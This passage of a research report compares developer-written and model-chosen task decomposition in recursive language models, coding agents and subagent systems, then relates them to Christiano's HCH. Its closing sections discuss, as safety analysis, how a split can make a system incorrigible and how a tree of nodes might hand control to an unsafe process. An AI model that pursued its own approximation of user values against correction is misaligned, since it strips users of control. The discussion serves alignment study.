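Four of λ-RLM's seven losses were on CodeQA. Roy and colleagues attribute them to splits that their library couldn't express. The models divided repositories by file or by function, or went back to earlier parts after reading later ones. This is a plausible advantage of letting the model choose, but the scores are weak evidence for it because there were only 23 CodeQA questions. The largest loss, 62.1 against 55.7, amounts to about one and a half questions.

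The largest gain was on OOLONG-Pairs, where the average over all nine models rose from 17.1 to 45.7. λ-RLM has the model label the entries and then forms the pairs with ordinary code. An RLM can do the same, although Roy and colleagues write that it has to do the pairing with the model. In the run by Zhang and colleagues that listed 8,515 pairs, Qwen3-Coder chose the same split as λ-RLM's developers. A capable model can find this split, so part of the gain for weaker models probably comes from not having to program it.

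### Problems with the λ-RLM evidence

Step 3 of the procedure is hard to reconcile with the results. Five of the nine models have context windows of 128,000 tokens, so nearly all the inputs for three of the tasks should have gone to them in one call, and λ-RLM should have scored about the same as a direct call. But Llama 8B scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs in direct calls and 31.6 with λ-RLM. These scores are averages over five input lengths. If only the longest inputs were too big for the window, the average could have risen by no more than 20 points, even if λ-RLM got all of those inputs right. The system that produced the results probably didn't follow the printed algorithm. If it did, most of the comparisons with these five models were between an RLM and a single call, and they provide little evidence about the effect of who chose the split.

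The direct calls also scored surprisingly low on S-NIAH, between 2.8 and 35.2. In Wang's tests, two stronger models got every answer right in direct calls and scored only 85 and 90 as depth-1 RLMs, whereas Roy and colleagues report that an RLM raised the scores of all nine of their models. Weaker models should do worse at this task, but the task is to find one planted item, and a score of 35.2 from a 405-billion-parameter model suggests a problem with the set-up.

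Some of the figures for Qwen3-235B match figures published for GPT-5. Its direct scores of 44.0 on OOLONG, 24.0 on CodeQA and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs are the same as GPT-5's in Zhang and colleagues' paper. Its RLM score of 56.5 on OOLONG is the same as the GPT-5 result that Wang quotes from an earlier version of that paper. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-235B on OOLONG, its direct score was 30 and its RLM score was 38. The matches may be coincidences, but someone should repeat the runs before relying on them.

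The theory has problems too. According to one theorem, cutting the text into *k* = 2 pieces at each level is cheapest. When the researchers tried random values of *k* from 2 to 100 with Qwen3-8B on OOLONG, the score fell from 48.3 to 31.5. They took this as support for the theorem, although they attributed the drop partly to *k* = 2 giving too few chunks. Their planner doesn't use the theorem. It sets *k* by a rule involving a square root, which gives *k* = 5 in their worked example.

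The theorem goes wrong because it minimises an upper bound on the cost instead of the cost itself. The bound rises with *k*, but the actual number of calls may not. In the worked example, cutting 131,000 tokens into five parts takes six calls. Halving the text until no piece is larger than those parts takes three rounds and produces eight pieces, which require nine calls.

Roy and colleagues also claim that λ-RLM's accuracy falls only slowly as the text gets longer. Suppose the model handles each piece correctly with probability *a*, and the answer is right only if every piece is. Their proof correctly gives an accuracy of *a* raised to the power *k*^*d*, the number of pieces, but the result they draw from it raises *a* only to the power *d*, the number of levels. With 16 pieces, four levels and 95% accuracy per piece, the first formula gives 44% and the second 81%. Fixed splitting therefore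 accumulates errors as other kinds of splitting do, unless the answer depends on only one piece.

The comparison also changed more than the choice of split. An RLM can fail because the model chose a bad split or because it implemented a good one with buggy code, and λ-RLM removes both risks. Replacing the combinators with free-form code cut Qwen3-8B's OOLONG score from 48.3 to 24.1, but this test doesn't separate the two causes either.

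The developers also had the advantage of knowing what kinds of question to expect. Roy and colleagues note that their library covers the patterns in their own experiments. The RLM used Zhang and colleagues' prompts, which were not written for any Llama or Mistral model. When the researchers removed the model's one choice by labelling every OOLONG task "classify", the wrong label lowered the score by 7.1 points. A developer who knew the task could have set "aggregate" in advance and avoided that drop.

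### Human hints for GPT-5.2

Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a stronger model, GPT-5.2. They used LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems that each contain smaller problems that depend on one another's answers. They tested the model alone and as an RLM, with and without human advice on how to decompose the problems.

| GPT-5.2 | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
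|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Alone, with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Letting GPT-5.2 choose its own splits raised its overall score by about 12 points, and the hints added another 15. Without hints, the RLM did far better than the model alone at chess and logic, but its score was lower in maths (5.6, against 26.0) and computer science (11.0, against 40.4). With hints, the RLM beat the model alone in every subject.

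The hints don't contain a split for any particular problem. They describe a general procedure:

1. A sub-call lists the smaller problems word for word, and notes which ones depend on which.
2. The root model sends out every problem whose inputs are ready, all at once, with the earlier answers copied in.
3. It checks each answer before using it, either by asking again in different words or by testing whether the value is plausible.
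4. Once all the answers are in, it puts together the final result without recalculating anything.

The hints also forbid the root model to solve anything itself. They include the instruction "You do NO math" and require the model to stop if it is writing code that searches for a solution. A human therefore chose the kind of split, but GPT-5.2 still had to find the split for each problem.

This makes it hard to say which part of the advice helped. The ban on solving problems in code may explain much of the recovery in maths, where the unaided RLM had done much worse than a direct call. The checks in step 3 could have helped even if the split had stayed the same. The hints also include warning signs, such as fewer than three batches of sub-calls after two turns, which look like responses to failures in earlier runs. If those runs used the same problems, the gain is somewhat inflated.

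When GPT-5.2 worked in a single call, the hints made it worse in every subject except maths. Zhang and colleagues found that it got confused without separate calls to keep the smaller problems apart. In maths, the single call with hints scored 37.0, the best of the four results, so the hints were useful there even without a system to carry out the split.

### Choosing among several model-written programs

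Human guidance is one way to improve a model's splits. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, instead had the model make several attempts and choose among them. Their method, SRLM, runs eight RLMs on the same question and keeps the ones that gave the most common answer. It then scores each remaining run as

*s* = *L* × Σ ln(*c*ₜ/100),

where *L* is the number of tokens the run produced and *c*ₜ is the confidence, out of 100, that the model stated at step *t*. The score is never above zero, and SRLM picks the run closest to zero, which favours short and confident runs.

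As defined, this last step can't change the answer, because every run that reaches it gave the same answer. But Alizadeh and colleagues report that the full method beat majority voting alone. The difference must come from ties or from a looser way of deciding which answers agree.

SRLM beat a single RLM on all three tasks in the main comparison. GPT-5's score on OOLONG rose from 53.0 to 65.5, and Qwen3-Coder's on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 37.1 to 59.7. Alizadeh and colleagues describe these as gains within the same time budget, which is true only because the eight runs happen in parallel. Together they use about eight times as much computation. The results show how much the score depends on which program the model happens to write. A fixed program splits a given text the same way every time, so it avoids this source of variation, though its leaves can still give different replies.

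The same experiments partly replicate the original RLM results. The table shows how the score changed when the root model could make sub-calls, first in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and then in Alizadeh and colleagues' reruns.

| | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | +3.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | +20.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | −10.0 | +6.0 |
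| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | −1.3 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | +4.5 | +6.6 |

Four of the six effects changed direction. CodeQA and OOLONG have only 50 questions each here, so differences of a few points mean little. OOLONG was the only benchmark where sub-calls helped both models both times. Alizadeh and colleagues concluded that most of an RLM's benefit comes from letting the model handle the text through code, rather than from recursion. This conclusion fits the results on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus better than those on OOLONG-Pairs, which they didn't test.

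Further tests on OOLONG covered lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Below 131,000 tokens, RLMs often did worse than the same model reading the text directly. Recursion helped most with code and structured data, and less with long dialogues and documents, where the evidence is spread throughout the text.

### Fixed pipelines and mixtures

The nearest thing to an independent check on λ-RLM's results with weak models comes from Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO*. They compared an RLM with two fixed pipelines. Chain-of-Agents reads the pieces in order and passes notes from each call to the next. LLM×MapReduce puts the question to every piece at once, and then makes one step to combine the evidence. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

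| Method | LongBench v2 | RULER-QA | ∞Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in one call | 30.6 | not tested | 57.9 |
| Chain-of-Agents | 26.7 | 45.1 | 32.2 |
| LLM×MapReduce | 30.6 | 73.6 | 45.1 |
| RLM | 9.8 | 6.8 | 15.3 |
| DISCO | 35.3 | 77.8 | 60.7 |

Both fixed pipelines did far better than the RLM, and the same was true for Qwen3-14B. LongBench v2 questions have four answer options, so guessing would score about 25, and an RLM that scores 9.8 must often fail to return a valid answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that models without enough coding ability struggle as RLMs. These results therefore mostly measure whether a small model can operate an RLM, and are weak evidence of how well it chooses splits.

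On ∞Bench, a benchmark of questions about long books, both fixed pipelines did worse than a single call given as much of the text as would fit.

In DISCO, Chen and colleagues' own system, the program cuts the text into pieces of 4,096 tokens, and a small "worker" model reads each one. A "driver" model, which never reads the text, breaks the user's question into simple lookups, such as finding a person's date of birth, and sends them to all the workers. It then reasons from their replies, and can make a new plan up to ten times if something is missing. The developer therefore fixes how to split the text but leaves the model to choose how to split the question. DISCO scored highest on all three tests, but it also used a different model to read the pieces, so the division of labour may not be the only reason.

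Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, propose another mixture. They see model-written loops as similar to GOTO, a command that could jump to any line of a program and that programmers later replaced with loops and conditions that were easier to follow. In their system, the model instead supplies a list of items, a prompt and the required format for the replies. A fixed tool then runs the prompt on every item, checks the format and retries any failures. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model, their agent scored higher on OOLONG than the coding agent Claude Code at every length from 32,000 to a million tokens.

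They didn't test an RLM, and their company makes the winning agent, so the result is weak evidence about the choice of split. But the design separates two things that λ-RLM changed together. The model still decides what the items are and what to ask about each one, while ordinary software runs the loop. Elicit's rebuilt product divides the work similarly.

### How the advantage changes with stronger models

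λ-RLM's average lead shrank from 20 points with weak models to about 16 with medium ones and 6 with strong ones. The individual scores are questionable, but the trend makes sense and Chen and colleagues' results support the low end of it. Weak models make so many programming mistakes that almost any working split written by a developer beats their own. Better programmers lose less this way, and can benefit from splits that a fixed library doesn't contain.

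If programming mistakes explain most of the lead, it should keep shrinking as models improve. Training models to run an RLM should shrink it further, since none of the models in Roy and colleagues' comparison had been trained to do so, and RLM-27B's gains suggest that such training helps.

Human advice about strategy may stay useful for longer. GPT-5.2 could write working code, but it often used the code to try to solve problems that it should have passed to sub-calls. A page or two of general instructions corrected this, but such instructions could become part of a model's training, and developers would then no longer need to supply them. For strong models on texts that fit in the context window, whether to split at all may be a more pressing question, since Kimi K2 did best on OOLONG without splitting.

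Nobody has yet run an experiment that isolates the choice of split. Such an experiment would give a model and a developer the same combinators and the same software to run them, and let each decide which combinators to use and how finely to cut the text. Any difference in scores would then come from their choices. Ehrlich and Blackman's tools would suit this experiment, as would λ-RLM with the planner's settings left to the model. The existing studies also all use models well behind the current best.

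None of these studies included a person who reads each question and then splits it, as Hugh does in HCH. Roy and colleagues' developers wrote their splits for six types of task, and Zhang and colleagues wrote one procedure for a whole benchmark. All the tests also had answer keys, so they can't show who would choose better splits for questions without answer keys, the kind that interested Ought.

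## Coding and research agents that took over the splitting from developers

Software repair provides another kind of evidence about fixed programs and model-chosen splits. Developers in this field started with both approaches, tested them on shared benchmarks and paid for whichever they used.

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post with the same title, quotes its distinction between workflows and agents. In a *workflow*, developers connect model calls in a pattern they set beforehand. In an *agent*, the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use, such as a web search or a command line.

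The distinction between workflows and agents only roughly matches the one between developer-written and model-chosen decomposition. The guide gave five workflow patterns, which Trilogy AI's *Claude Code's Dynamic Workflows* lists as prompt chaining, routing, parallelization, orchestrator-workers and evaluator-optimizer. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model splits the task and other calls do the parts, so the developer fixes the arrangement but not the split. An agent, meanwhile, may never split its task into separate calls for subtasks, and may instead work through everything in one long context, one action at a time.

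### Agentless

SWE-bench is a collection of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. A system receives a report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. In 2024, most systems built for this were agents that opened files, ran commands and decided what to do next.

*Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) asked whether agents were necessary. It argued that the models of the time often misused tools and chose poorly when they had many possible actions. Models were also bad at filtering out misleading information, so one wrong step could spoil all the later ones. An attempt could take 30 or 40 turns, which made the wrong step hard to find.

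Their own system, Agentless, always follows the same sequence:

1. The model reads the names of the project's files and folders and picks the most suspicious files. A separate search adds files whose text resembles the problem report.
2. The model reads an outline of these files and picks the classes and functions to examine.
3. It reads the full code of those parts and picks the places to edit. The program repeats this step to get four sets of places.
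4. For each set, the model writes ten possible fixes.
5. The model writes tests that should reproduce the problem, and the program runs them on the original code to find one that does.
6. The program keeps the fixes that do best on the project's existing tests and the new one, and submits the most common of them.

The table compares Agentless with some of the open-source agents of that year on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems.

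| System | Model | Problems solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | not given |
| OpenDevin with CodeAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| Moatless | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $0.17 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |

Agentless had the highest score of any open-source system, but it solved only four more problems than AutoCodeRover-v2, which used the same model. Eight closed systems scored higher, the best at 43.0%, and at least one of them was built on an earlier version of Agentless. The fixed program therefore did about as well as the open agents and cost less than most of them, which surprised people. OpenAI used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and its first reasoning model, o1.

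Xia and colleagues also measured where the sequence failed. For 82% of the problems, the files chosen in step 1 included every file that the project's own developers changed in their fix. After step 3, the four sets of places together covered every place the developers changed for only 56% of the problems, although a different fix can also work. At least one of the 40 candidate fixes was correct for 126 problems, but the program submitted a correct one for 96.

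*PatchPilot* (2025), which classes Agentless as "human-based planning", points out that Agentless can't revise the location, the fixes or the tests when validation fails. A person who saw every fix fail its tests would suspect that the location was wrong. A developer could add a loop to search again in that case, but would have to anticipate each kind of failure that called for a loop.

### What leads on coding benchmarks now

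Scores on the original benchmarks are no longer a good measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked problems, as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes the newer benchmark's problems as larger, with reference solutions that change 107 lines across four files on average.

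Scale tests models inside simple agents. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the output, and this repeats for up to 250 turns. The developers do not prescribe a sequence of locating, repairing and validating. SWE-bench's own comparison of models also uses "just a simple ReAct agent loop" with a command line. Its software, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, is kept minimal so that the results depend on the model rather than the program around it.

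In Scale's first tests, GPT-4o solved 4.9% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 23.3%, using the same agent software. Muse Spark 1.1 now leads Scale's leaderboard with 61.5%. The leaderboard doesn't include the newest Claude models, for which Anthropic reports higher scores. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro*, which tracks published results, lists 93.0% for Claude Fable 5.2, from Anthropic's November 2026 system card. A year earlier, the best models solved less than half of these problems.

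Anthropic doesn't name the software it used for that score. LLM Reference lists the software for some of its top 25 results, and all of them are agent systems, such as OpenHands, Claude Code or mini-swe-agent, rather than fixed pipelines.

Newer tests still leave room for improvement. The table shows results from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which groups both tests under "agentic coding".

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierSWE v2 |
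|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | 61.2% |

These results show that agents lead, but they don't show how much of the lead comes from letting the model choose its own steps. Measuring that would require running a system like Agentless on a current model. Training would also favour agents in that comparison, because laboratories now train models to work in loops of this kind.

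Instructions that helped older models can also hold newer ones back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes launch advice that existing prompts are "often too prescriptive for Fable", and that developers should consider removing them if the model does better without them. Xia and colleagues justified their fixed sequence by the weaknesses of the models they had, so the sequence is more likely to hinder models as those weaknesses shrink.

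### Lead models and subagents

A single agent does one thing at a time and eventually fills its context window. Current products therefore let a lead model start *subagents*, which are agents with their own contexts, and assign each a part of the work.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers several ways to split a task among agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* distinguishes them by where the plan is kept. In the simplest, Claude writes instructions for a few subagents, reads their results and decides what to do next. Every result goes into Claude's context, which limits how many subagents it can manage. In an agent team, a lead agent similarly supervises a handful of longer-running agents, which share a task list.

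In a *dynamic workflow*, Claude instead writes a script that starts the subagents, and ordinary software runs the script. Agentpedia dates the first release to May 28, 2026. Despite the name, this isn't a workflow in Schluntz and Zhang's sense, because Claude writes the code path after receiving the task.

Anthropic's sample script checks a website's code for pages that fail to confirm who the user is:

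1. One subagent lists the relevant files, in a format that the script can read.
2. The script starts one subagent for each file and has it look for missing checks.
3. The script drops the results of any subagents that failed and returns the rest.

The script keeps the intermediate results in variables, as an RLM does, so only the final answer reaches Claude's context. But Claude writes the whole script before any subagent starts, whereas an RLM writes its code piece by piece. Claude can respond to the results by writing another script, and Anthropic describes requests that lead to three scripts in a row, one to understand the code, one to change it and one to check the change. Each subagent still decides how to do its own part.

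By default, up to 16 subagents can run at once, and one run can start at most 1,000. Claude can also choose which model each subagent uses, according to Anthropic's *A harness for every task*, so it can give routine parts to a cheaper model.

Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Jarred Sumner used the feature to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The first script worked out how the new code should manage memory for each data structure. The second had hundreds of agents translate the files in parallel, with two reviewers for each file. A third stage repaired the result until it compiled and the tests ran cleanly. The project took eleven days and produced about 750,000 lines of code, which passed 99.8% of the existing tests. The new version was not yet in production when Anthropic described it.

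It is hard to tell how much the model's choice of split contributed. Translating a program file by file is an obvious way to divide the work, and Sumner, who knew the code well, was directing the project. A developer could have written a similar script by hand, so the gain was probably in not having to write a new one for each stage.

Other companies have adopted the same design. In Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, the model follows instructions for writing such scripts. In *Dynamic Workflow*, Teknium presents these instructions as an answer to Claude Code's feature and argues that the useful idea is moving the plan and the intermediate results out of the context window, not simply adding subagents. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* compares the feature with Perplexity's Search as Code, in which a model writes a Python program that may run thousands of search operations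 for one question.

### What delegation gains and costs

Fewer publications measure the gain than describe the features. R&D World (2026) collected some measurements for two models from Anthropic's system card, using BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

| Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3 | 88.5 |

Delegation removed about 44% of the remaining errors for Mythos 5 and about 27% for Opus 4.8. These figures don't include how much computation each setup used, so some of the gain may come from using more of it. Giving one agent the same computing budget would be a fairer test.

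The largest published example is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model on several famous open problems and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents took part and that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison, the Navier–Stokes work took 88 hours and involved 2.7 million messages between agents and others and about 130 billion tokens of output. Those tokens would cost $6.5 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used for an estimate covering all the problems.

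MENA Startup Digest's *OpenAI Says AI System Solved Navier-Stokes Problem After 88 Hours* describes 10,000 agents that tried different approaches, exchanged findings and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine promising ideas. The agents worked more like a research community than a tree of subquestions, because they could learn of one another's results before any of them had finished. A developer could hardly have written the split in advance, because nobody knew which approach would work. But the model was also more capable than any OpenAI had released, so the result doesn't show how much using so many agents added.

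Few users can spend on this scale. Anthropic warns that dynamic workflows can use far more tokens than an ordinary session, and it recommends trying one on a small part of a task first. Although Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate more than a thousand subagents, Claude Code's default guideline is to aim for fewer than ten. A warning appears if a run schedules more than 25 agents or looks likely to exceed 1.5 million tokens. The user can raise or turn off both the guideline and the warning threshold.

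### Why developers keep fixed pipelines

Cost is the clearest reason for developers to keep writing some of the steps themselves. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis showing that Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task. O'Shei recommends sending work to cheaper, faster models first and using Fable only when they fail. A developer who follows this advice is writing a small fixed program that routes tasks between models, and routing was one of the five workflow patterns in Anthropic's 2024 guide.

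Some tasks have the same steps every time. rickhigh, a developer who writes about Anthropic's software for building agents, advises using a workflow or even a single call for these instead of an agent. An agent would use tokens to work out a procedure the developer already knows, and might choose a different one on each run. A company that checks thousands of invoices, for example, usually wants the same checks on all of them.

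Fixed stages also make debugging easier. When Agentless fails, a developer can check whether the first step kept the right file and whether the second kept the right function. Xia and colleagues could count the losses at each stage because every run had the same stages. If they had been studying agents that chose their own steps, they would first have had to work out which actions were comparable.

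Fixed pipelines remain in use, though the evidence is a set of examples rather than a count. Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents* shows Java developers how to build the workflow patterns with a widely used framework. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used a simplified version of Agentless to train and test a model on software repair. Because the pipeline set the other steps in advance, reinforcement learning could focus on writing the fix, and the model didn't also have to learn to plan or use tools.

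Claude Code's `/deep-research` command runs a fixed pipeline that searches the web from several angles, checks the sources against one another, votes on each claim and writes a report. Users can also save a script that Claude wrote for one task and reuse it on later ones, for example to review every proposed change to a project. The split is then fixed before the new task arrives, as in automated workflow search, but Claude Code does not search for the script with the best score. To make interrupted runs repeatable, it stops scripts from using random numbers or reading the current time.

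### What the shift means for competitiveness

Ought worried in 2023 that hand-written decompositions would not be competitive as a safer way of building AI systems, because people who adopted them would give up too much performance or money. It expected models to take over most of the splitting. In software repair, models did so within about two years of Agentless matching the best open-source agents.

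For a new and difficult task, writing a fixed program now usually costs more than running an agent, because it requires study by a skilled person, whose time costs more than most agent runs. If the task recurs thousands of times, the agent's repeated planning costs more than that initial study. Developers who insisted on writing every split themselves would therefore be at the greatest disadvantage on unfamiliar work, where the laboratories are also competing hardest.

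Software repair probably makes the shift to model-chosen decomposition look easier than it would be in other fields. An agent can run the tests, see that its plan failed and try another, and laboratories can use the same tests to train it. Without such a check, an agent's freedom to change plans is less useful.

Competition has also not removed explicit structure from these products. Anthropic and Nous Research both moved the plan from the model's context into a script so that they could run more agents, and the script defines the split in code before the subagents start. But it has become harder to keep having a person write each new split.

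## Which kind of system is closer to HCH

Christiano's definition of HCH implies four conditions on whoever does the splitting. Fixed programs and RLMs each fail some of them.

### Four conditions on the splitter

In HCH, a human decides how to split the question. A developer who writes a recipe by hand fits that description, and the root model of an RLM doesn't. However, HCH needs Hugh himself only at the top of the tree, and everything below him is a machine that answers exactly as he would. A model could therefore take Hugh's place if it imitated him well enough, but laboratories don't train the root models in RLMs to copy any particular person's way of splitting.

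The splitter also has to see the particular question before deciding how to split it. Developers of fixed programs know only the type of question they expect. Their programs can branch, as λ-RLM does among its six task types, but the developers wrote each branch for a question they imagined. An RLM meets this condition easily, as GPT-5 did when it searched for a Filipino stew and a beauty pageant.

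Hugh can ask follow-up questions after seeing an answer, and some systems of both kinds can too. A fixed program can include follow-up questions, like the second search in DSPy's HotpotQA pipeline, but the developer decides how many there are and what they are for. An RLM can change its approach after every round of code. Not all model-chosen splits are this flexible. In Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the model finishes writing the script before any subagent replies.

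Finally, the split has to help produce the answer that this human would give. Hugh says what he believes after consulting his copies, rather than trying to maximise a score. One of Ought's recipes records a person's view of how to judge a trial. The developers tuned it against an answer key, but they could reject a change that raised the score for a bad reason. That protection is lost if an optimiser rewrites the steps. When models learn to split from rewards for correct results, the training doesn't favour the split that a careful person would choose.

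This condition matters for safety because a split can go wrong even when every subquestion looks harmless. In an example from Christiano's *Universality and security amplification*, one node asks what the user wants, receives a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Together, the two questions commit the system to pursuing an approximate description, and a user who tried to correct it would obstruct that pursuit. Christiano calls this *incorrigible*, meaning that the system no longer cooperates with the user or leaves them in control.

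In a later discussion, Christiano recommended asking what the system should do, given its best guess about the user's values. This version allows for the guess being wrong, so checking with the user remains worthwhile. The difference in wording is small, and Christiano doubted that a sensible person would get it right without knowing which kinds of optimisation cause trouble. A developer with this knowledge could write the better question into a fixed program or an RLM's prompt.

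| Condition | Hand-written fixed program | RLM |
|---|---|---|
| A human chooses the split | Yes | No |
| The choice comes after the particular question | No, apart from prepared branches | Yes |
| Later subquestions can depend on earlier answers | Only as the developer planned | Yes |
| The split serves the answer that the human would give | Partly, through the developer's judgement | Not reliably |

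Which system is closer depends on what HCH is used for, so counting the rows doesn't settle it. If HCH is used to define a person's considered judgement, the first and last rows are essential, and a fixed program written by a careful person is closer, although it contains that person's judgement only about a type of question. If HCH is used as a model of computation, in which a node can be anything that asks and answers questions, an RLM is much closer. But the hope that HCH would be safe came from having a human at each node, so an RLM's similar tree structure is no reason to trust it.

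Christiano later used the name HCH for a stronger version as well. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which he endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes its nodes as also able to message one another and use a shared memory. This version describes recent agent systems better than the plain tree does. Claude Code's agent teams share a task list, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents exchanged findings while they worked. The steps of an ICE recipe, by contrast, keep no memory.

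The FAQ also advises readers to imagine a corrigible assistant at each node instead of a human. People should expect the assistant to reason in ways they approve of, but not to reason as they do. This is a looser standard than imitation, and a model that chose its own splits could meet it, but someone would have to show that people approve of those splits, including the unfamiliar ones.

### Saunders's three readings

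William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2019 that people were imagining HCH in a way that gave them the wrong reasons to think it safe. Saunders described three versions of the human at each node.

In the *Mechanical Turk* version, named after Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the human is a hired worker called Bob. Bob sees one question of reasonable length, thinks for a short time, and either answers or sends subquestions to other workers. The case for safety is that Bob means well and thinks like a human, and that the workers write to one another in ordinary language, which other people can monitor.

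In the *Lookup Table* version, a safety team led by Alice writes 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning. For each one, the team writes the subquestions and some simple code for combining the answers. Nobody makes decisions during the run, because the "human" at each node is this table. The case for safety depends on the team's expertise and on whatever proofs and tests it can produce.

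In the *Overseer's Manual* version, the team writes instructions for splitting questions safely, and Bob studies and applies them while the team monitors his work. The team has run many experiments with people like Bob, so it knows roughly what he will do. Saunders compares Bob to a translator, who can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though nobody could print all the possible translations. Bob is likewise a compressed form of a table too large to write.

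Saunders thought Bob's good intentions were not enough alone. A large tree of Bobs might deliberately or accidentally hand control to an unsafe process, and Saunders found it hard to trust that this wouldn't happen as the tree grew. Preparation by Alice's team might prevent it, but Saunders left open how much was needed.

These versions roughly match the systems in this report. A model that splits tasks freely resembles the Mechanical Turk version, a fixed program resembles the Lookup Table, and a model with written guidance resembles the Overseer's Manual. RLMs mostly fit the Overseer's Manual, since their prompts recommend ways of splitting tasks. GPT-5.2 also fit it when it followed Zhang and colleagues' page of hints.

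Neither kind of system matches HCH completely, and a model that chooses its own decomposition differs from HCH in the most important respect. The case for trusting Bob depends on his being a well-meaning person. A model's sub-calls may still be in readable language, but somebody has to establish separately that the model means well.

A fixed program differs from Alice's table mainly in size. The table has an entry for every question that can arrive at any node, so it can split two similar questions quite differently. It can also have entries for the follow-up questions that a surprising answer would prompt. A fixed program such as Agentless uses one sequence for all software problems. Even though the team wrote the table years earlier, it would come close to meeting the condition that the split fit the particular question. A real program fails this condition because its few entries must each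 cover many questions.

Unlike the table, the programs also use models. In Ought's placebo recipe, a model reads each paragraph and uses its own judgement, and no team has worked out its output in advance.

How well the RLM prompt matches Alice's manual depends on whether the reader behaves predictably. Alice's team tested people like Bob, but Qwen3-Coder responded badly to the RLM prompt that Zhang and colleagues had written for GPT-5. The contents also differ, since Alice's manual explains how to split questions without taking control away from the user, whereas the RLM prompts and hints explain how to get correct answers.

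### The objection that this is hand-coded reasoning

Wei Dai replied that the table and the manual had costs as well as benefits. One attraction of Christiano's approach, as the researcher Daniel Dewey had put it, was that a system could learn to reason in ways that humans endorse. Researchers wouldn't have to find and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before building it. Alice's team has to solve those problems in advance if it writes a table. The same is true of the manual to the extent that Bob merely applies it.

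Another commenter thought that both versions sounded like GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI", the tradition of writing out a machine's reasoning by hand. If so, HCH hasn't done much to simplify the problem of saying what an aligned system should do, because Alice now has to solve it.

Saunders agreed with Dai "to some extent", but pointed to two differences. Bob can notice a typo in a question and still answer sensibly, while a table might fail. The team can also make the table more robust by adding entries, such as misspelled versions of every question, or a thousand extra questions that check whether something has gone wrong. A short formal theory of reasoning can't accommodate such additions. The team would still need some process for correcting every way that reasoning can fail, so Saunders thought the task might be easier than devising such a theory but still tricky. Saunders told the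 other commenter that HCH might make a safe hand-written system easier to specify, but that this was hard to argue rigorously without an actual specification.

Dai's objection applies strongly to fixed programs, whose performance is limited by their developers' foresight, but less to the steps inside them. A model that reads paragraphs for an ICE recipe can cope with a typing error as well as Bob can, but it can't notice that the recipe uses the wrong question and replace it with a better one.

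A third commenter worried that meanings would drift as questions passed from worker to worker, because people understand words slightly differently. HCH itself largely avoids this, since every node is the same Hugh. An RLM that uses one model throughout has a similar advantage, but in many of Zhang and colleagues' runs GPT-5 wrote the questions and GPT-5-mini answered them. Saunders suggested that a manual with definitions and examples could reduce the drift, which the instructions in a recipe also do.

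### How much each node may see

Whether a team could write all of Hugh's splits in advance depends on how much text he sees at once. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) distinguished two kinds of overseer, the person who splits and answers questions at a node. A *high-bandwidth* overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the input and replies as fits in that time. A *low-bandwidth* overseer may see only questions and replies from a fixed, finite set, but can pass other material to further copies without looking at it.

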